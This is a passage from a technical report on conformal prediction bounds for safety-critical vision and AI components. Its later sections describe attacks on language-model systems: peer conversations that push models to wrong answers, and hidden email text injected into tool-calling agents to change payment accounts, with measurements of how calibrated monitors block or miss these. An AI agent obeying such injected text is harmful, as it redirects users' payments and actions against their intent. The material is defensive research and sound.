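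The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one noisy copy of each picture. It calibrates at a stricter failure rate, chosen so that the rate under attack still meets the target. Processing 5,000 pictures with a large model took under three minutes, while a comparable method that used 128 copies took almost six hours. The guarantee averages over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, so the system must draw fresh noise for every input.

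Another test used a model that marks the parts of a street picture that might contain a pedestrian, with a target of missing at most 15% of pedestrian pixels. The robust version marked 25% of the picture on average and the ordinary version 19%, although pedestrians filled only 1.6%. A vehicle that treated every marked area as occupied would have little room to drive.

Requiring a stricter failure rate is practical at a 90% target but not at the vehicle's. If an attacker may change one frame per encounter by half the noise level, the engineers must show a failure rate of 0.0075% without an attack to keep the camera model's rate under attack at 0.05%. This takes about 49,000 encounters with no violation instead of 7,376. If the attacker may change all 100 frames this much, the combined change is ten times larger and the required rate falls below 1 in 10¹⁶, which no test could support. Bounding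 the worst score in each frame avoids this problem because the permitted attack then adds metres to the threshold without changing the required number of encounters.

A check that needs less computation can also replace the certificate. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, tested quickly whether an attack could have changed a classifier's prediction. They calibrated the test so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs pass although an attack has changed the prediction. On the 1,000-class collection, the full certificate took 2,000 runs of the model per picture and approved 70% of pictures. The quick test took 51 runs and approved 56%, with a measured false approval rate of 2.3%. Neither test checks whether the original prediction was right, and only 56% of all pictures were both approved by the full certificate and correctly classified.

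### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can edit the calibration data can lower the threshold by hiding the largest errors. Suppose the engineers set the threshold at the 996th of 1,000 scores, ranked from lowest to highest, and the attacker edits the ten worst records so that they get low scores. The 996th score is now the one that ranked 986th before the edit, and the average failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

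Random corruption does far less harm than adversarial corruption. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) describes the standard model, in which each record has a small probability ε of coming from some unknown other distribution. Because this corruption replaces good and bad records alike, it can hide failures only by diluting them. A failure rate of α in the corrupted data implies a true rate of at most α/(1 − ε). With 1% corruption, a bound of 0.05% becomes 0.0505%. Worst-case corrections raise the conformal threshold to allow for any unknown distribution, but they still assume that the corruption doesn't depend on the records it replaces.

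The engineers can allow for deliberate poisoning by declaring the largest number of records that anyone could have altered and counting all of them as violations. If up to five records might be false, the camera model needs about 23,300 encounters with no observed violation, three times the usual number. Five in 23,300 is a strict limit, and the engineers would need access logs and signed files to support it.

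*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) handles a different threat, in which the attacker makes limited changes to the calibration inputs or labels. It bounds how far those changes could move the scores, much as for evasion. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) sets separate limits on the poisoning of training and calibration data. A prediction set is "coverage reliable" if poisoning within those limits can't remove a class from it, and "size reliable" if such poisoning can't add one.

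Poisoning the training data alone usually just raises the threshold, as anything else that makes the model worse would. The exception is a hidden trigger, such as a pattern on a jacket that the poisoned model has learned to misjudge. The calibration encounters won't contain the pattern, so the bound doesn't cover encounters that do.

### Changes outside the declared limit

None of these methods covers a change larger than the declared limit, or one of a different kind. Gendler and colleagues tell users to check that the limit is realistic, because coverage may fail if it isn't. A limit that allows only small pixel changes usually isn't realistic for a vehicle on a street. A sticker that covers 1% of a 1,000 by 600 pixel picture, and changes the colour values there by half their range, makes a change of size 67, more than 250 times the largest limit in the experiments above.

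Designers can sometimes choose a score that the attacker can't influence. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes this approach for network traffic, where an attacker controls only some features of a connection. If the permitted changes leave the score unchanged, the ordinary guarantee holds without an extra margin. The camera model can't use this approach while it relies on pixels alone, but a sticker wouldn't affect a radar reading.

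A robust bound holds even if the attacker chose the change to the input after studying earlier outputs, but not if the attacker also chooses which encounters take place. Someone who notices that the vehicle brakes late beside a certain wall at dusk can send people there every evening without altering the images. Online methods, such as the one in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), can keep the long-run error rate on target even then, but they require the correct answers during operation. More generally, no bound calibrated on assessment data covers behaviour that differs in operation.

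### Wrong answers from other models

An attacker can also change what the model reads alongside the question without changing the question itself. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied systems in which language models see each other's answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science and one on common misconceptions. They calibrated the prediction sets while each model answered alone, then repeated the questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

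With one threshold for all four models, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The invented peers' wrong answers removed the correct option from the set for about 20% of questions and added it for about 3%. When the peers disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%.

Hu and Su also combined the four models into a single predictor by averaging their probabilities. Its coverage fell from 90% to 76% overall, and from 87% to 47% on a group of low-confidence questions. An operator who monitored only the overall figure would miss most of the drop in that group.

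With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when they answered alone, so confidence was a poor predictor of resistance to pressure. Hu and Su found that how often a model abandoned its answer under pressure was a better predictor, and engineers can measure this rate before deployment.

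Reweighting the calibration cases, as Tibshirani and colleagues do, can't restore the error bound. The questions are the same in operation as in calibration, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. But the model's probability of answering the same question correctly has changed, which Hu and Su call a score-mechanism shift. Engineers could treat the conversation as part of the input, but they would then need to know how often each conversation occurs, which the attacker decides.

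Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored overall coverage to 90% and coverage of the low-confidence group to 84%. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Hu and Su considered a system that acts when the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a human. After recalibration, it acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% under normal conditions. Recalibration also requires examples of the pressure an attacker will apply, and a different conversation could have a different effect.

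Without recalibration, that system sometimes acted on the attacker's answer. When pressure changed the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the figure was 71%. Hu and Su recommend against letting a system act on a single-answer set if other agents can influence it.

### Wording a claim against a declared threat

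"The camera model is robust to attack" can't serve as a contract, because it doesn't identify the attack. A usable version might read:

> With 97.5% confidence, the camera model overestimates the distance by more than 1 metre in at most 1 in 2,000 daytime encounters on the surveyed routes. This holds even if an attacker changes every picture by up to 0.03 and has altered up to five of the 23,300 calibration encounters, but not if the attacker chooses which encounters take place.

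The engineers could support this claim by running a verifier on every recorded encounter and finding no worst-case overestimate above 1 metre. They would need separate evidence for each limit. A secure connection between the camera and the computer might make large digital changes implausible, but it wouldn't stop anyone from putting a sticker on a jacket. The safety case should list such excluded attacks and state what protects against each one, such as a second sensor or a cap on the number of attempts. A certified gate on an AI agent's tool calls needs the same kind of claim, with its limit expressed in messages or commands instead of pixels.

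If the engineers have only tried some attacks, they should name those attacks in the claim and report the results as a test. The failure rate under the strongest attack they tried estimates a lower bound on the highest failure rate an adversary could cause, but the contract requires an upper bound.

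## Error rates for particular inputs and groups

A bound that holds for 99% of all encounters can still fail for almost all pedestrians at night. Suppose night-time pedestrians make up 1% of the delivery vehicle's encounters. The engineers' 1,000 calibration encounters include ten of them, and these have the ten largest distance errors. The threshold for a 1% failure rate is the 991st smallest error, which is the smallest of the ten night errors. The camera model's error exceeds this threshold in nine of the ten night encounters and in none of the others. The 1% guarantee is still valid because it applies to the failure rate across all encounters.

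If the overall failure rate is at most ε, the failure rate within a group that makes up a share p of all cases is at most ε/p. The group can't contain more failures than there are in total, and it may contain all of them. An overall rate of 1% therefore allows a rate of 5% in a group that makes up a fifth of cases, and 100% in a group that makes up a hundredth.

Making prediction sets as small as possible can concentrate the errors in rare cases. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed quantities, X and Y. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc. When that disc is used to predict Y from X, the prediction set contains Y 97% of the time if X is at its average, and never if X is more than 2.15 standard deviations away from it.

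### Why no method can cover every input

The engineers might want a bound that holds for each individual picture. Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful distribution-free method can provide this when the inputs are continuous. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) states that if a method's prediction interval contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution of the data and almost every input x, then the interval has infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

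The proof changes the distribution in a place where the calibration data can't reveal the change:

1. Suppose that, for some set of pictures, the method returns an interval no longer than C metres with probability greater than α.
2. Shrink that set until 1,000 calibration encounters almost certainly include none of its pictures.
3. Imagine a second world that differs only in this set, where the true distances are spread evenly over a range thousands of times longer than C.
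4. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same short intervals, and in the second world these almost always miss the true distance.

The guarantee must hold in both worlds, so the intervals can't be short in the first. The argument also applies to the camera model, which needs only a lower limit on the distance, if the second world puts the pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle. The lower limit would then have to be zero for at least a fraction 1 − α of calibration sets. For classifiers, Vovk showed that every label, right or wrong, must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With ten labels and α = 10%, the sets contain at least nine labels on average.

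The result doesn't apply to inputs that recur. If the only input were "day" or "night", the engineers could calibrate each separately. They could also assume that errors change smoothly from one picture to the next, but the bound would then depend on an assumption they can't check for every picture.

### All groups above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that the failure rate be at most α in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of cases, without anyone having to name the groups. A crude solution is to keep the overall failure rate at most αδ, since the rate in any such group is then at most αδ/δ = α. For α = 10% and δ = 1%, the overall rate can be at most 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 encounters without a failure, compared with 29 for an overall rate of 10%.

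They proved that hardly anything does better. Let L(q) be the shortest average interval length that gives coverage q, for someone who knows the distribution exactly. If no single input has positive probability, any method with the guarantee for all groups has an average length of at least

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

for the most favourable c between 0 and 1. This is never less than (1 − α) × L(1 − αδ). In the example, the intervals must be at least 90% as long as the shortest ones with 99.9% coverage. For normally distributed errors, 99.9% intervals are twice as long as 90% intervals.

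The difficulty arises because pictures don't repeat. In a very large collection of encounters, some list of pictures therefore identifies exactly the 1% with the largest errors. That list is one of the groups the method must protect, so the bound must hold in 90% of those encounters, which leaves an overall failure rate of 0.1%.

The engineers need a short list of groups, because restricting the groups to sets of similar pictures isn't enough. Barber and colleagues considered groups that contain every input within some distance of a chosen point. If the inputs have at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of cases, a method whose guarantee needs only exchangeability faces the same lower limit on length. A color picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million dimensions, so 1,000 encounters are far too few.

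### Separate calibration for named groups

The simplest approach is to calibrate each named group on its own cases. Vovk proved that the average failure rate within each group is then at most α if the cases are exchangeable. If encounters are independent, the exact binomial calculation bounds each group's failure rate at a stated confidence.

Each group needs as much data as the whole population did before. To show a 1% failure rate at night with 95% confidence, the engineers need 299 night encounters without a violation. Collecting these through ordinary driving would take about 29,900 encounters, or 1,500 hours. If they drive only at night and meet five pedestrians an hour, they need 60 hours. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases, but for a 1% failure rate, 99 cases is the minimum for a finite threshold.

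When groups overlap, as "night" and "children" do, the engineers can use the largest threshold of any group the encounter belongs to, since a larger threshold can't raise the failure rate in the other groups. But this doesn't guarantee a similar rate for children at night. If children make up 5% of night encounters and the night failure rate is 1%, the rate for children at night could be 20%.

### Calibration by true class

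A classifier's error rate often differs between classes, so Vovk gives each class its own threshold, computed only from calibration cases of that class. Because the true class is unknown, the program tests each possible label against that label's threshold. If the road user is a cyclist, the prediction set omits "cyclist" with probability at most α, whatever the error rates for other road users.

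In Vovk's spam experiment, where the target error rate was 5%, the ordinary method made errors on an average of 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of genuine email. With a separate threshold for each class, the rates were 5.2% and 5.1%, but the share of messages that got both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Classes can also have different targets. Vovk notes that losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting spam through. Similarly, a vehicle's designers could set a stricter limit for pedestrians than for litter bins.

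Each class again needs a full calibration set, which is a problem for rare road users such as people in wheelchairs. But the guarantee still holds if cyclists become more common, provided that they look the same as before. The guarantee doesn't limit how often a particular output is wrong. If 1% of pedestrians get the label "no pedestrian", the share of "no pedestrian" outputs that are wrong still depends on how common pedestrians are.

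### Overlapping groups and gradual conditions

Darkness comes on gradually, so any boundary between day and night is arbitrary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace groups with weighting functions. Exact coverage at every input is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. This is impossible to achieve for every f, so they require it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is ordinary average coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the result is coverage for that group. If f rises steadily with darkness, the result is coverage for a route on which dark encounters are correspondingly more common.

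The method replaces the single threshold with a threshold function, such as a constant plus a multiple of the darkness. It fits this function by quantile regression, which penalises scores above the threshold by 1 − α per unit and scores below it by α per unit. The fit includes the new case, with a trial value for its unknown score. At the best fit, shifting the threshold slightly in the direction of any f in the class can't reduce the penalty. So, apart from scores exactly on the threshold, the f-weighted coverage across all the cases equals 1 − α. The new case is exchangeable with the others, so the same holds for it on average.

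For every non-negative f in the class, coverage is then at least 1 − α in the population that f describes. For a list of overlapping groups, Gibbs and colleagues also show that coverage of a group G exceeds 1 − α by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of cases in G),

if the scores vary continuously. With five groups and 1,000 cases, this is 2.5 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of encounters. For a group that makes up 1%, it is 50 points, so the formula doesn't rule out a much larger threshold than necessary. When the groups don't overlap, the method is equivalent to calibrating each separately and needs just as many cases from each.

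Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on predictions of violent crime in American communities, with 650 calibration cases and a 90% target. Split conformal prediction met the target only on average, while their method also met it when they weighted communities by the percentage of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. To get a stated confidence, a team could fit the threshold function on one set of encounters, keep it fixed, and count the violations in each group on another set.

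### Cases that the system selects

Sometimes the group that matters depends on the system's own decision, as when a classifier acts only if its prediction set contains a single label. Gibbs and colleagues mention drug discovery, where an overall guarantee can hold even if the intervals are too narrow for the most promising compounds, the ones a laboratory will pursue.

The delivery vehicle has a similar problem. Suppose it keeps its speed in 30% of encounters, and the camera model overestimates the distance by more than 1 metre in 0.6% of encounters. An overestimate makes the vehicle more likely to keep its speed. If all these errors occur in encounters where it keeps its speed, 2% of its decisions to do so rely on an overestimate of more than 1 metre.

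Selection-conditional coverage means that the bound holds at the stated rate among the selected cases. If the selection rule was fixed beforehand and is applied to each encounter separately, engineers can run it on their recordings and calibrate on the encounters it selects. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1% takes 299 selected encounters with no violations. If the rule selects 30% of encounters, engineers need about 1,000 recorded encounters to get that many.

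This simple filter can fail if the rule also depends on earlier decisions, because swapping two cases could then change which ones the system selects. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) uses a permutation test for such rules. Its experiment on drug properties used a rule that depended on past selections, with a coverage target of 60%. Over 10,000 runs, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage among the selected cases stayed well below the target. An existing method, EXPRESS, was too conservative, while the new method always returned informative sets when it had 40 labelled cases.

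### Tool calls by language-model agents

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied group-wise calibration to AI agents that call software tools. For example, an agent that pays an invoice fills in fields such as the amount and account number, and text hidden in an email might change the account number. The researchers gave each field a role, such as "target" for recipients and accounts, "credential" for passwords, or "content" for message text. A field counts as a violation if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intention and the monitor let the change through.

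Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields allows a violation rate of up to about 8% among target fields. On InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks, a monitor with an overall limit of 10% kept the total violation rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

Role-stratified risk control gives each role its own threshold and limit. The monitor scores a field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and blocks it if the score is above the threshold for its role. The study had 145 to 531 target fields for calibration for each of its six language models, so the lowest average violation rate the method could guarantee ranged from 0.2% to 0.7%.

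Credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 calibration fields for any model. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands to support a 1% limit, but that limit applies only to the pool as a whole. If credentials make up 4% of the pool, a quarter of them could be violations without the pool exceeding 1%. Even all 91 credential fields from the six models would support a limit of only about 3% with 95% confidence.

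The researchers replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, travel and office software. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Monitor | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if the monitor rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores a trusted value | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
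| Fixed threshold for each field, uncalibrated | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The safety comparison favours role-based limits, because they were set at 1% or 2% for targets and credentials, while the overall limit was 10%. In a fairer test, the researchers calibrated four single-threshold monitors to a 1% limit on target violations. Each monitor exceeded the limit for at least one model, and the worst rate was 21.2%. The role-based rates were between 0.0% and 0.3%. However, the score in this test used the attacker's instructions, which a real monitor wouldn't have.

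The test sets were also small. In one set of results, zero observed violations were compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%, above the 1% limit.

Setting a separate threshold for each role helped more than the conformal correction did. When the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and changed the attacks or models, uncorrected thresholds for each role met the limit as often as the conformal ones.

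The violation rate also depends on how common attacks are. In the study, attackers had tampered with the source text for 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they did so for only 1% of fields in operation, the monitor would meet a 1% limit even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which is calibration by true class with "attacked" as the class. The guarantee then holds however common attacks are, as long as the attacks themselves stay the same.

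### Bounds for the states that a proof uses

A proof often uses a component's contract only in certain states, but this doesn't always require a separate error bound for those states. Suppose the camera model matters only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. An unsafe encounter then requires both this event and a camera error, so unsafe encounters can't be more common than camera errors. A bound on the camera's overall error rate is therefore enough when the safety target is for the rate of unsafe encounters among all encounters.

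A backup component needs an error bound for the cases in which the primary component fails. Suppose a vehicle's radar misses the pedestrian in 1% of encounters, and a camera model serves as the backup. To claim that both fail in at most 0.01% of encounters, the engineers must show that the camera model fails in at most 1% of the encounters that the radar misses, which takes 299 such encounters with no camera failure. Collecting these through random driving would take as long as testing for joint failure directly. The engineers therefore need less data only if they can find or stage encounters that the radar misses and show that these resemble the ones in ordinary driving.

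Separate bounds are also necessary when a limit applies to each state, or when the states may become more or less common. For example, a new controller might drive closer to pedestrians, which is one reason to use perception bounds that depend on the state. Correcting for a shift in the overall distribution isn't sufficient, because the correction can preserve average coverage and still leave large coverage errors at individual inputs, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*.

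### Choosing groups from a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, is a better source of groups than the columns that happen to be in a database. For the delivery vehicle, it might list night, low sun, heavy rain, small children and people who step out from behind parked vans. In each case, the camera model could plausibly do worse or an error would do more harm.

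The engineers should define the groups before they see the calibration errors. Intuition about which groups are difficult can be wrong. In Vovk's experiment, the error rate was 2.9% for messages with many dollar signs, which look like spam, and 6.7% for the rest. Gibbs and colleagues look for weak groups by estimating coverage around individual cases. In the crime data, they found that coverage was too low for communities with older residents. A team that finds such a group in its development data should check that group's coverage on fresh encounters.

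If the thresholds differ between groups, the vehicle must recognise the group during operation. A light sensor can detect night, but the camera may not reliably distinguish a child from an adult. In that case, the engineers could use the children's threshold for everyone. With a fixed 1-metre contract, they need to identify the groups only in the recordings, because they count every group's violations against the same limit.

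The 5% allowance for a wrong certificate must also be split among the groups. With ten groups, certifying a 1% limit takes 528 encounters per group without a violation, instead of 299. Combinations are a bigger problem, because six yes-or-no conditions produce 64 of them. Testing a combination separately makes sense only if there is reason to expect a joint effect, such as headlights reflecting off a wet road at night.

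The limits needn't be equal. If night encounters make up 1% of the total and fail at most 1% of the time, they use at most 0.01 percentage points of the camera model's 0.05% allowance. The model can still meet its average target, but a pedestrian at night faces up to 20 times the permitted average failure rate. Whoever accepts the risk should see both the average limit and the night limit.

### Hazards that nobody listed

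The ε/p rule also applies to groups that nobody thought of. If the camera model meets its overall limit of 0.05%, the failure rate in an unlisted condition depends on how common the condition is:

| Share of encounters | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% or less | 100% |

At 20 encounters an hour, a condition that makes up 0.05% of encounters occurs about once every 100 hours, and the camera model could fail every time it occurs. An attacker who discovers the condition could make it occur far more often.

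Colombo derives a similar limit for individual inputs. At most a share δ of inputs can have a failure rate above α/δ, so with α = 0.05%, no more than 1% of pictures can have a failure rate above 5%. A tighter limit uses the variance of the failure rate across inputs. Colombo estimated this variance on four data sets, with a 5% target, and got values between 0.007 and 0.015. But the method estimates each input's failure rate from a few similar cases. With five cases, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095 even if every input had the same failure rate. The tighter limit also requires a known bound on the error of these estimates, which the engineers would have to justify separately.

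Without further assumptions, the main way to reduce the risk from unlisted conditions is to lower the overall failure rate. Engineers can also add protection that doesn't depend on recognising the condition, such as a lower top speed or a sensor that works on a different physical principle. If several violations in operation share an unlisted feature, they can add it as a new group and collect encounters for it.

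## Measured results for vision components

Calibrated vision models usually meet their coverage targets on images that resemble the calibration set. For the delivery vehicle's contract, the guarantee must also cover the error that affects the controller and apply to each encounter rather than each image. The prediction sets must also be small enough for the vehicle to keep moving.

### What counts as an error in object detection

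An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score and a probability for every class. It can miss a pedestrian, draw the box in the wrong place, or label the pedestrian as a litter bin. These errors need separate losses because they have different remedies. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes and so reduces misses. Adding a margin around each box allows for errors in its position but can't recover a missed pedestrian. Returning a set of several labels allows for a wrong class.

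To compute any of these losses, engineers need a rule that matches predicted boxes to real objects. A common rule divides the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If no box overlaps a pedestrian enough, the detector has missed that pedestrian.

### Railway signals

In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied the detection of signals on French railways. They collected 3,414 pictures from videos of 41 lines and set a target failure rate of 10%. They calibrated three pretrained detectors on 1,914 pictures and tested them on the other 1,500. They also trained two detectors further on railway pictures, then calibrated these on 1,000 pictures and tested them on another 1,000.

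One version of the guarantee covers only signals that the detector found, and requires the enlarged box to contain the whole signal. Another averages over images and counts missed signals as failures. A looser form of the second measures how much of each signal's area the boxes leave uncovered. The table shows the factor by which a fixed margin in pixels lengthened the sides of the boxes.

| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals, whole signal covered | All signals, area covered |
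|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| DETR, pretrained | 1.81 | impossible | impossible |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, further trained | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, further trained | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

Two detectors returned no box for so many pictures that no margin could bring the loss down to 10%. The further-trained YOLOv5m returned few boxes but placed them accurately, so its margins were the smallest when only detected signals were counted and the largest when all signals were counted. A safety argument has to use the figures for all signals.

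On the test pictures, the boxes contained 92% to 99% of the detected signals. The average loss over all signals, detected or not, was 10% to 12%, and the excess over the target could be due to chance.

The real miss rate may be higher than the measured one. The team selected video frames by running a pretrained detector over the videos, then labelled every visible signal in those frames by hand. A signal the detector missed could enter the data only if the detector found something else in the same frame. Frames without signals also count as zero loss, which lowers the average. If a third of the frames had no signals, an average loss of 10% would mean 15% among the rest.

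A train needs to recognise each signal at some point before reaching it, so the relevant error rate is per approach. Andéol and colleagues selected frames at least five seconds apart to limit correlation, and their results don't show how often a detector misses a signal throughout an approach. They think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to achieve a low enough risk.

### Calibrating all three detection errors

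Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the confidence threshold, the margin and the label sets on the same pictures:

1. Choose a confidence threshold that limits the loss from having too few boxes, for example to 2%. One version of this loss counts a picture as a failure if it has fewer boxes than objects.
2. Match each real object to its nearest remaining box.
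3. Choose a margin and a rule for label sets that limit the average position loss and the average class loss to 5% each. The two together then stay within 10%.

Using the same pictures twice would normally weaken the guarantee. The method avoids this by calculating the margin with a slightly stricter confidence threshold than the one it installs. Under the matching rule, an extra box can become an object's nearest match and increase the position loss, so the method replaces each loss with an upper bound that never rises as the number of boxes grows.

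An evaluation of the method used 2,500 pictures for calibration and 2,500 for testing, all from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. With a 10% target, the combined loss in the best configurations was between 8.3% and 10.0%. The detector DETR kept about 26 boxes per picture. The size of the sets depended heavily on the matching rule.

| Boxes matched by | Growth of box sides | Labels per box |
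|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 29.1 times | 46.8 |
| Margin needed to cover the object | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| Probability of the correct class | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| A mixture of margin and class | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

Matching by position can pick a box with the wrong label, and matching by class can pick one on the other side of the picture. No matching rule gave both tight boxes and small label sets at the 10% target. At 20%, the mixture came close, with sides 1.04 times as long and an average of 0.9 labels per box, so some sets were empty.

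Large label sets may do little harm if a braking controller treats every box as an obstacle, since it doesn't need to distinguish 80 classes. False boxes matter more, because the guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. With 26 boxes per picture, the vehicle might brake for many things that aren't there. The smallest margins also came from the loss that measures covered area, so part of a pedestrian may extend outside the box. The guarantee holds on average over pictures and calibration sets, with no stated confidence for the installed detector.

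*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates sets of class labels to 99% coverage and box positions to about 90%, on COCO and two collections of street scenes. Andéol and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind don't also guarantee the number of objects found.

### Runways

A camera-based landing system first finds the runway and crops the picture around it. It then locates the runway's corners in the crop and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The calculation is unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so the crop has to contain the whole runway.

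*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) tests calibrated margins on two small runway detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. Before calibration, the detectors scored 97% and 98% on a standard accuracy measure that requires only sufficient overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When the predicted box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. Adding the calibrated margins, which averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

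Measured coverage was 73.9% to 77.1%, against a target of only 70%. The excess probably comes from calibrating the four sides of each box separately and adding up their failure rates. The sides grew by 11% to 16%, which is small enough for the next stage.

This guarantee is close to a usable contract in the event it covers and the size of its sets, but a crop may still cut off part of the runway in 30% of pictures. The experiments used 2,315 real and synthetic pictures, so the guarantee applies to that mixture, not to real landings alone. The contract would also need operating limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives such limits for camera-based landing, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees.

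### Labels for every pixel

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. A calibrated version can give a pixel a set of several labels, as in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024). Requiring every pixel's set to contain its true label is too restrictive, according to *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), because a single wrong pixel then counts as a failure. Researchers commonly limit the false negative rate instead. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) defines this rate as the fraction of true foreground pixels that the prediction set misses.

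A model can have a low false negative rate over pixels and still miss a whole pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian 8 metres away fills 6,000 pixels and another of the same size 40 metres away fills 240. If the model detects every pixel of the near pedestrian and none of the distant one, it misses 3.8% of the pedestrian pixels and still meets a 5% limit. A vehicle would need a loss that counts missed pedestrians, where a pedestrian is detected only if the model finds a minimum share of their pixels.

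The marked area can also be too large to act on, as in Zargarbashi and colleagues' test on street images. When some groups of images are too small to calibrate separately, *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* limits a weighted average of the risk across groups, so a rare group can still exceed the limit.

### Predicted paths

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates the regions that two versions of a predictor give for a vehicle's future position. Coverage came close to the 95% target, and the regions grew for predictions further ahead, up to five seconds. A braking controller needs coverage of the whole path, which may be lower because the calibration applies to single positions.

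The regions can also be far too large. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrates a simple constant-velocity predictor on 1,000 cases from the nuScenes driving data. For 90% coverage, the error limit is about 24 metres, while the delivery vehicle's braking proof allows half a metre of error in a pedestrian's predicted path.

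That study also tested the predictor under changed conditions. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely affected the errors, with 90th percentiles of 23.9 and 23.7 metres, because the predictor's error depends on how vehicles move. Calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns required a correction for the shift. A check of the vehicle's location would have missed this change in manoeuvre. One corrected method restored average coverage to 90.5%, but did not provide the intended confidence for individual calibration sets.

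### Performance in each driving situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate a component's performance separately for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. Their method is Bayesian rather than conformal, but it uses explicit contracts. Each contract's assumptions describe how probable each situation is, and its guarantees describe how often the component succeeds in it.

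With the method's usual prior, r detections and s misses in a situation give an expected detection rate of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). The method also gives an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which shrinks as more data are collected. If the vehicle is only 80% sure that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 to the miss count for rain and 0.2 to the miss count for dry weather. An overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

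The team applied this to YOLOv12, a recent detector, on street pictures from BDD100K.

| Situation | People detected | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% |

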